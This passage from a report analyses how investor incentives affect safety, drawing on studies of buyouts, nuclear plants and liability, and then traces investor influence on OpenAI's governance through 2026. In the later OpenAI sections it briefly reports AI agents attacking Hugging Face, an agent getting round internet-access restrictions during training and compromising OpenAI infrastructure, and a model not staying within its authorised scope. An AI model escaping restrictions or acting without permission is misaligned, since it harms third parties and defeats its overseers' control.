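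The main doubt is that using distance corrects for how patients choose a home but not for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy. These firms favoured large, urban homes with low ratings. Deaths weren't already rising at those homes before the sale, which is reassuring, but the firms might have had a different effect on the homes they passed over. Without the distance method, the estimated increase in deaths is 2% rather than 11%.

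There is some evidence of harm in hospitals too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites research in which private equity ownership raised complications among hospital patients by 25% and cut staff by 11.6%. The centre also gives an 11% figure for nursing-home deaths, but this seems to repeat Gupta and colleagues' estimate, so it shouldn't count as separate support.

### Private equity in other workplaces

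Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite. They studied American companies that left the stock market through buyouts between 1997 and 2007. They matched each factory, warehouse or shop with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, then compared injuries over the four years before and after the sale.

Before the buyouts, there were about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 workers. That rate fell by 11% to 15% relative to the matched sites, or about three to five fewer injuries a year at a site of average size. The improvement began in the second year, perhaps because new owners need time to change how people work.

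Companies report these injuries themselves, but the decline doesn't appear to be just a result of the new owners recording fewer of them. After the buyout, government inspectors who arrived unannounced were 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation than before. The owners also don't appear to have lowered the injury rate by closing the most dangerous sites, since job cuts were concentrated at the safer ones.

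Cohn and colleagues couldn't assign buyouts at random, so the buyers may have picked companies that were ready to improve. They also found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample was small. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which followed 56,000 Dutch employees, found no evidence that buyouts harmed their health, but employees already in poor health lost far more income than the others.

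### Why the two results differ

The most convincing explanation is that an injured worker costs a company more than a patient's death costs a nursing home. When a worker is injured, the company loses working time, pays higher insurance premiums and may face a fine or a lawsuit. Measures that prevent injuries often also raise output. For example, stopping people from running faulty machines protects a factory's equipment as well as its workers.

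Nursing homes get about 75% of their revenue from government programmes, which pay a fixed amount per day whatever the quality of care. Families find quality hard to judge, and earlier studies found little or no response to official ratings. About a third of patients go to the nearest home. The fall in ratings after buyouts came entirely from homes that depended more than most on Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which private equity owners increased staffing at nursing homes that faced a lot of competition and cut it at those that faced little.

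Another difference is that the companies in the injury study had just left the stock market. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that buyers sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, adding that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment." Some of the improvement may therefore have come from escaping quarterly scrutiny rather than from private equity's own methods. In both studies, safety results were worse where debt was heavier.

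Private equity managers had much the same incentives in both industries, yet safety moved in opposite directions. So we can't tell whether a company will become more dangerous just from how badly an investor wants profit. We also need to know whether accidents reduce that profit.

### Nuclear plants after their sale

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, so they had only a weak incentive to run their plants well. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost a lot of money whenever a reactor stopped. Critics feared they would neglect safety.

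*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. In a summary of the research, Hausman reports that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation fell after the sales. The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare. The sold plants also produced much more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

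Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with its data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. While this disagreement remains, the most cautious reading is that profit-seeking owners didn't make routine safety noticeably worse, which is still a useful finding because critics had predicted they would.

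None of these measures directly tracks the risk of the accident people fear most. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year. Fifty such reactors would have a 95% chance of operating for ten years without one. If new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be 90%, so we could easily see no accidents and miss the change. Hausman assumes that small incidents rise and fall with the risk of disaster, but can't test this.

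Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, because the threat of a shutdown makes carelessness expensive. A plant that is about to close has less future revenue to protect, so its owner may skip repairs. Liability is a weaker threat, because American law limits what a plant's owner must pay after a disaster. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the liability cover that plants had to maintain at about $660 million, far less than a severe accident could cost.

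### When a parent company stops paying for pollution

The studies discussed so far all examine a change of owner, which alters many things at once. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines companies that kept the same owners but had a change in who would pay for harm.

American law can require companies to clean up land they contaminate with toxic waste. Before 1998, if a subsidiary couldn't afford the cleanup, courts in some parts of the country were more willing than others to make its parent company pay. That year the Supreme Court ruled, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, that a parent isn't liable just because it takes an active part in a subsidiary's general affairs. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that a parent is still liable if it directly manages operations related to pollution,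 or if a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the companies.

Suppose a subsidiary has $20 million in assets and faces a $100 million clean-up. A parent that had to cover the shortfall would lose another $80 million. After the ruling, a parent that stayed out of decisions about waste could usually leave others to pay that $80 million.

The ruling gave parent companies more protection in regions where courts had previously been tougher on them and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries in the two groups of regions. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection, because subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, notes that they cut pollution-control measures related to production by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found that the less solvent subsidiaries accounted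 for the increase, as the theory of firms too poor to pay for harm predicts.

The main doubt about the study is that it depends on a single ruling. Other changes in the affected regions around 1998 could distort the estimate, although they would have to affect the weaker subsidiaries most to produce the same pattern. Emissions are also only a proxy for harm, because a tonne of waste does more damage in some places than in others.

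The ruling may also have discouraged parents from supervising safety, because a parent that directs how its subsidiary handles waste risks becoming liable for it. A legal rule that punishes involvement more than neglect could have the same effect on an AI developer's owners.

### Pressure from the stock market

Listed companies face pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts, and a company that only just meets them is more likely to have strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, compared injuries at American companies that met or just beat forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

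Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that only just met their target. About one worker in 24 was injured in the years when this happened, compared with one in 27 in other years. Employees had heavier workloads, and the companies had cut spending that managers could easily postpone. The pattern was weaker where unions were strong and where injury claims had more effect on insurance premiums, so it seems managers economised on safety where doing so was cheapest.

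Unusually busy years, which can raise both profits and injuries without anyone neglecting safety, probably don't explain the result. If they did, companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had the most injuries, and they didn't. But other differences between companies that narrowly met their forecasts and the rest could still explain it.

*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) found that independent private companies emitted less greenhouse gas and were less likely to incur environmental penalties than similar listed companies. Companies backed by private equity were no different from listed ones. The comparison controls for industry, location and many other characteristics, but it doesn't use changes of ownership that could be treated as random, so independent private companies may have cleaner plants for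 other reasons.

Among listed companies, those with more mutual-fund shareholders emitted less. This modestly supports the idea that diversified investors restrain harm to outsiders, but these funds may also prefer to buy shares in cleaner companies.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied research rather than safety. Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, so Bernstein compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the stock market has fallen since they applied, which has little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used these market movements to isolate the effect of going public.

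After an IPO, the quality of a company's own patents, measured by citations from later patents, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms' inventions.

The study is relevant to AI because safety research, like early-stage invention, takes a long time and is hard for shareholders to value. A newly listed developer such as Anthropic could lose researchers in the same way. But the inventors in Bernstein's study may have left because they could finally sell their shares, rather than because shareholders demanded quick results. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a developer can protect its research budget from shareholders but can't easily stop rich employees from leaving.

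Being listed also has advantages for safety. Listed companies have to disclose more, attract more attention from journalists, and can raise money more easily when they need to replace dangerous equipment. The research suggests that stock-market pressure can harm safety, especially when a company is close to missing a target, but it doesn't show that private companies are always safer.

### Firms owned by foundations

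Some large companies, particularly Danish ones such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, belong to foundations that have no shareholders. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other Danish companies.

The other studies suggest that less debt and more patience should help safety. But low borrowing and long survival don't show that a company has few accidents. Founders who hand a company to a foundation may also have been cautious all along, in which case the company would have behaved similarly under another owner.

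Foundations can also push companies to move faster. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk wanted faster change as competitors gained ground in weight-loss drugs, and in 2025 the company's chair and other independent directors left after a dispute with the foundation. A foundation that depends on one company for its income has a strong interest in that company's commercial success.

Studies of charities that run a service directly provide better evidence on quality. Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared nonprofit nursing homes with for-profit ones. All statistically significant differences favoured the nonprofit homes in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in three. The results of the rest were less consistent. Most of the studies were observational, so part of the difference may reflect the patients and places that nonprofits serve.

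### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Profit-seeking owners appear to do best when poor safety quickly costs them money and worst when someone else bears the cost.

| Setting | Who can see how safe it is | Do accidents stop revenue? | Who bears the cost of harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces after buyouts | Managers, workers and inspectors | Often, for a while | Workers, but also the company | 11–15% fewer injuries |
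| Nuclear plants after sale | A specialist regulator | Yes | The owner, up to a limit | No clear decline in routine safety |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Inspectors; families only poorly | Rarely | Mostly patients | 11% more deaths |
| Subsidiaries after the 1998 ruling | Mainly the company | Rarely | Often neighbours or taxpayers | 5–9% more toxic emissions |
| Frontier AI | Customers see common faults but not rare dangers | Rarely so far | Often outsiders | Unknown |

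Customers can observe some kinds of AI safety. A business will notice if a model leaks its data, deletes its files or often gives wrong answers, and can move to another supplier. Preventing these faults also makes the product better, so in this respect frontier AI resembles the workplaces in the injury study.

Customers can't easily tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it would escape human control in unusual circumstances. Most of the potential victims aren't customers. Here AI looks more like the nursing homes or the polluting subsidiaries. In one respect it is worse than the nursing homes, because their patients could in principle have chosen another provider.

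Accidents have not yet stopped AI developers from earning money the way they stop a nuclear plant. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the quarter when its models attacked Hugging Face. Its pauses after the security incidents cost it something, but it could keep selling its existing models, whereas a reactor that is shut down earns nothing. No American regulator has the power over frontier models that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors, so the strongest reason to expect profit to improve nuclear safety largely doesn't apply to AI developers.

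As the earlier arithmetic showed, limited liability would shield a developer's shareholders from most of the cost of a catastrophe. The pollution study suggests that companies pollute more when their owners have this kind of protection. The increase was moderate, though, and came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, so the study gives more reason to worry about a struggling developer than about Alphabet.

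Fixed payments could make an AI developer behave more like an indebted nursing home. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power don't count as ordinary debt, but Anthropic must meet them even when sales are poor, just as HCR ManorCare had to pay its rent. Anthropic's large cash reserves reduce the pressure from these payments for now.

These studies are an imperfect guide to AI. Private equity firms take full control of the companies they buy and can replace the managers, while most investors in frontier developers hold minority stakes, and some, including Amazon and Google at Anthropic, have no votes. A complete change of owner therefore probably has a larger effect than an ordinary AI investor could. But nursing homes and power plants don't compete to be first to build a product that might take over the whole market, so these studies omit a pressure that could make AI investors' demands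 for speed more dangerous.

These studies also mostly measure frequent, fairly small harms. A company can get better at preventing these while a much larger danger grows. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to Cohn and colleagues, investigators found that managers under pressure to cut costs had twice removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets. A panel that later reviewed BP's American refineries concluded that the company had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. An AI developer could similarly take a fall in harmful answers and service failures as a sign that it is unlikely to lose control of a model.

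A reasonable starting estimate is that a change in owners' incentives raises or lowers the rate of everyday harms by about 5% to 15%. Stronger profit incentives will probably reduce faults that customers notice and pay to avoid, but they will probably increase harm to outsiders unless a regulator or a court can make the developer pay for it. The 5% to 15% range may be badly wrong for catastrophes, because no industry in these studies had enough of them to measure. The typical effect of ownership may also be smaller than the published figures suggest, because journals tend to publish clear results more readily than null ones.

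## Trace investors' influence at OpenAI

Finding out whether investors changed a particular decision at an AI developer requires following decisions inside one company, because averages from other industries can't show this. OpenAI is the best-documented case. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it. Executives testified at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and some of their private messages became public.

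### A procedure for tracing influence

1. List who has power over the company. Investors, staff or others may be able to appoint directors, veto decisions, withhold money, or leave and take something valuable with them.
2. Find a decision in which precaution conflicted with speed or revenue.
3. Look for evidence of pressure that dates from the time, such as messages, contracts and minutes. Later testimony is weaker, because witnesses know how things turned out and often have money or a reputation at stake.
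4. Ask what would have happened without the pressure. The company might have made the same choice to keep up with rivals, or because its managers wanted to.

A list of an investor's formal powers can overstate or understate its influence. An investor may never use its veto, or may get its way without any votes because the company needs its money.

The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had missed a three-year deadline for filing them. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on their merits, so the trial didn't settle which witnesses were right. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the charity's purpose.

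### The capped-profit structure of 2019

OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that they would need a very large computer, as Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified in the trial (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Donations wouldn't pay for one, so in 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary, under its control, that could take investors' money.

When OpenAI announced the change, it said that only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and that directors with stakes could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's principles ahead of profit. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity.

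A cap of this kind can change which risks investors want. In the earlier example, a diversified shareholder preferred the aggressive plan because success would make the firm worth $1,000 billion. If investors could collect the firm's full value, but only up to $500 billion, the cautious plan would still give them $185 billion on average, while the aggressive plan would give them only $100 billion (0.2 × 500). They would then prefer the cautious plan, unless the cap rose above $925 billion.

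The limit on investors' total returns rises as the company raises more money. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the limit would pass $925 billion once investors had put in $9.25 billion. With a cap of 20 times, they would have to put in about $46 billion to reach the same total. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, so its real limit is hard to calculate, but a cap on multiples restrains a company less when it raises tens of billions than when it raises a few hundred million.

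Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. Formally it was, since no investor could appoint a director.

Microsoft nevertheless gained other kinds of power as it invested $13 billion in three deals between 2019 and 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the company received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft could place 20 employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised the technology. It also supplied the computers. Its licence did not cover AGI, so the most powerful technology would have stayed with the charity.

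Nadella had a strong reason to want all this. In April 2022, when Microsoft was planning to invest another $10 billion, he told colleagues in an email that he worried OpenAI could overtake Microsoft as Microsoft had once overtaken IBM, according to GeekWire. IBM had relied on a young Microsoft for the software in its personal computers. Nadella was as worried about depending on a supplier as he was about the return on Microsoft's investment.

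### Why the board removed Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid". He agreed to return the following Tuesday night.

Sutskever was then a director. In his sworn testimony before the trial, which *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces, he said the independent directors had asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year. According to Piedmont Exedra, the memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

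McCauley said the board was concerned that Altman resisted oversight and was dishonest, and that other senior leaders were worried. Courthouse News reports that she and her colleagues were not confident they knew enough to make informed decisions, just as the stakes were about to get much higher.

One of the complaints concerned a safety check. According to The Next Web, McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the launch of GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the internal safety board. Sutskever's memo covered the same subject, but he had relied on what Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him. In his deposition he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

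The dismissal is therefore an imperfect test of investors' influence on safety. The board acted because it had concluded that it couldn't trust the chief executive to tell it what the company was doing, not because it wanted to delay a dangerous model over investors' objections. The dispute still matters for safety, because a board that can't get accurate information or replace the chief executive can't enforce any precaution.

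The vote was 4–0. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held the other two seats, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever for a majority. Unlike them, he was an employee and owned part of the company.

### Microsoft, the other investors and the staff

None of the three groups that wanted Altman back could outvote the board.

| Group | What it could withhold or take away | What it did |
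|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Computing power, and a new home for the staff | Offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and the staff, and commented on candidates for the new board |
| Venture investors | Money for a planned purchase of shares | Pressed for Altman's return and took legal advice |
| Employees | Their work | Threatened to resign almost unanimously |

Venture investors, including Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital, had the least power. Most had bought in through a $300 million purchase of existing shares that April, which gave them a share of profits but no control, according to Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*. They pushed openly for Altman's return, as Mollman (2023) reported on the Sunday in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*. By Monday some were studying their options with lawyers, according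 to Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023). Altman returned before any of them sued.

Microsoft could do far more. Late on Sunday Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. He also told a magazine that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to OpenAI's technology. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said, as quoted in The American Bazaar. He explained in court that he had wanted to reassure customers. The remark also implied that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed, which greatly weakened the board's position.

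Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He had feared that employees would leave en masse, and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or starting a competitor (Courthouse News). He could have had both motives. Offering jobs to a company's staff protects an investor if the company collapses, but it also makes a collapse easier by giving staff somewhere to go.

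Text messages show Microsoft's influence on the next board more directly. On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire reports that they opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had long sat on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

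Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, called the economist Larry Summers too risky a choice, but Summers became a director. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. But Microsoft's objections were hard to dismiss because it supplied OpenAI's computers and had just offered to hire all its employees.

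### What the employees had to lose

Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many of them had a lot of money at stake, because investors led by Thrive were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the April valuation.

The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Clark, Holmes and Victor report in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part thought the sale would not happen or would happen at a lower price. After Altman's return it was back on track, and investors were to buy up to $1 billion of shares, possibly more (The Information). If 700 employees had sold $1 billion of shares in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.4 million. Some investors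 dropped out after the dismissal, and others took their place once Altman was back (TipRanks, relaying Bloomberg).

Venture investors could therefore influence the board without having a vote or making a threat. Their willingness to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation depended on Altman, which gave the staff a financial reason to want him back.

It's much harder to show that money was the employees' main reason for signing. They may have admired Altman, distrusted a board that wouldn't explain itself, or expected their colleagues to leave. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also publicly promised to match their pay, so leaving would have cost them less. Comparing employees who had a lot of shares to sell with those who had none would reveal little, because nearly everyone signed.

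Sutskever signed too. He testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. He said he supported Altman's return because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

The board had the legal right to let the company collapse. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever accepted in his deposition that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but didn't think it was true then. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over leadership of OpenAI. According to Sutskever, the talks ended very quickly because of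 practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Without the employees' threat, the board could probably have waited for the investors' anger to pass. The threat would have been less credible without Microsoft, because few other employers could have offered 700 people enough computing power and the right to keep using OpenAI's technology. The most plausible reading is that the staff forced the reversal and that Microsoft and the planned share sale made this easier.

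### Did the new board change safety?

In court, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety had been the problem. He had wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". In an email from the weekend of the crisis, Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). This supports Nadella's account, since Microsoft's executives apparently saw the crisis as a quarrel between two people.

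Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on long-term risks, Campbell's own team and the Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI. Sutskever called the Superalignment team's work the most important for the long term.

These changes came after investors had helped to bring down the old board, but that doesn't show that investors wanted them. In their reported testimony, neither Campbell nor Sutskever blamed an investor for closing the teams. Campbell said OpenAI had become more focused on products over the years she worked there, and managers competing with Google might have made the same cuts without any pressure from investors. The new board later added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI safety. The present evidence shows that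 investors helped to decide who would oversee safety, but not that they made OpenAI drop a precaution.

### Money with a deadline

Investors put their next demands in writing. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. As described earlier, investors in that round could reclaim their money if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI agreed a round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

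Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* discussed whether OpenAI might owe investors $26.6 billion plus interest if it failed to end the charity's control in time. That sum matches the $6.6 billion raised in 2024 plus the reduced SoftBank round of $20 billion. OpenAI also stood to lose the other $20 billion that SoftBank and its partners had promised.

These terms are direct evidence of pressure because they attach a financial consequence to a specific decision, but they don't prove that the pressure caused it. OpenAI was already planning to convert before the 2024 round closed, since a conventional company can raise money and list its shares more easily. It may have willingly accepted a condition that matched its own plans. Finding out whether investors pushed for the conversion would require early drafts of the contracts that show who proposed the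 deadline.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have blocked the plan. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control. Investors did get ordinary shares without a cap on profits, and SoftBank still supplied the rest of its money that December. This suggests that investors cared more about getting those shares than about removing the charity's control.

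### The recapitalisation of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit subsidiary with a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, worth ten times the $13 billion it had invested. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

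Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set conditions for not objecting:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
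- The committee's chair, Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement, which also committed OpenAI to staying in the state.

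The condition about shareholders' interests goes much further than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance profit against purpose. If OpenAI follows it, the directors will disregard an investor's complaint that a safety test will delay a profitable model.

How well these powers work depends on the people who hold them. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. They also need accurate information from management, which McCauley said the previous board had lacked. The 2023 board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week.

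Investors gained financially from the restructuring. It removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI, according to Nadella's testimony. In the earlier example, removing a $500 billion limit would make investors prefer the aggressive plan, so the restructuring probably increased their appetite for risk while limiting their say over safety.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the charity gave up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the charity's stake was worth $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. That was about 23% of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, so new funding rounds had probably reduced the charity's percentage, though its power to appoint directors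 doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time of the restructuring, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Wording is usually poor evidence of conduct, but it has more legal weight here because, under Delaware's condition, directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone.

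### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, paused training of its latest models in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions count against the strongest version of the pressure thesis, which is that investors can reliably make OpenAI put speed first. But OpenAI had reasons to slow down besides concern for the public.

Security failures are the most obvious reason. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Press Trust of India reported that the September pause followed an incident in which an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even an owner who cared only about profit would want to stop a training run that might damage the company's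 systems or expose its secrets, so for a while safety and profit both favoured the same decision, as with factory injuries.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Business customers wouldn't want an agent that acted without permission, so shelving the model may also have protected sales.

Legal exposure gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack on 10 September, and by 12 September more than 15 states had opened their own. Hawley's investigation came too late to explain the August pause, but it could have influenced the later decisions, because another serious incident during an investigation would have been very expensive. If it did, this would be an example of outside pressure making a developer safer.

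OpenAI may also have expected to lose less by pausing in September than in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Altman had told staff the company was considering a slowdown, preferably alongside the rest of the industry. By then Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for a slowdown. But no binding agreement existed, and OpenAI had already paused in August without one.

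The third step of the procedure yields very little evidence for 2026. Investors may have accepted the pauses willingly or complained in private. The text messages about OpenAI's board became public only after two and a half years and a lawsuit, so the absence of similar public messages about the pauses is weak evidence that nobody sent any.

OpenAI's finances made pausing easier. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover 11 quarters of operating losses at the third quarter's rate of $10.9 billion, or eight quarters without the $35 billion that Amazon promised subject to conditions. This estimate is rough, because operating losses leave out much of what OpenAI spends on data centres. A developer that needed new money within weeks might have made a different choice, even with the same board and safety committee.

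### Why OpenAI put off its flotation

In an interview, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised time to go public, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had put up with such a complicated structure because it had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

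In October 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was aiming for a 2027 listing (cited in Fortune, 2025). By January 2026, the company was reportedly racing to list in the fourth quarter, ahead of Anthropic (Nolan, 2026). The financial case for haste had weakened by the second quarter, when PitchBook (2026) put the realistic date in mid to late 2027 because investors would want to see how OpenAI could turn $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations into cash.

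In June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards an IPO in 2027. The Decoder (2026) attributes this to volatile markets, the weak performance of SpaceX shares after its IPO, and OpenAI's heavy losses and stalled user numbers. In August Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", although it might list earlier if business went well, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

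Most of this happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so safety concerns can't explain why OpenAI first leaned towards waiting. They may explain why Altman closed off the remaining chance of a 2026 listing, but market conditions and legal exposure could too. A company that sells shares during 15 investigations has to describe them to buyers, who can sue if it leaves out something important.

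A delay may also have suited Altman personally, as he said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. When OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, it said that some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. If one of those things was pausing a training run without worrying about a daily share price, the delay was partly a way to avoid pressure that OpenAI could expect from investors in future, even if it felt none in September.

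The delay may have hurt OpenAI. An analyst in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* argued that the company was short of capital and needed public markets to cover its losses. Friar, however, told employees that the March funding gave the company flexibility. OpenAI raised another $11 billion privately in November, which supports her view, at least for the short term, but $122 billion is only about a tenth of its infrastructure obligations. OpenAI will need investors again, and they can set conditions as they did in 2024 and 2025.

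OpenAI will have to publish a prospectus before it lists, and this should describe its investors' most important rights. The conditions on Amazon's remaining $35 billion would be especially useful to know. If they include a listing date or a deadline for a more capable model, OpenAI risked losing that money when it delayed its flotation and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That would make Altman's claim that the company will act against its shareholders' interests more credible.

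## Trace owners' influence at Anthropic and at founder-controlled developers

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up a company that they hoped could withstand pressure from investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't. Those investors presumably feared that a board acting on principle would wreck their investment. The public has the opposite concern, that investors might get a cautious decision reversed.

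### From early backers to public shareholders

Some of Anthropic's first investors, such as Jaan Tallinn, cared about AI safety. FTX, another early investor, bought its stake in 2021. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. FTX later went bankrupt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that its estate sold the holding of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million. Backers who care about a company's mission can protect it only while they keep their shares, and only if those shares carry control rights.

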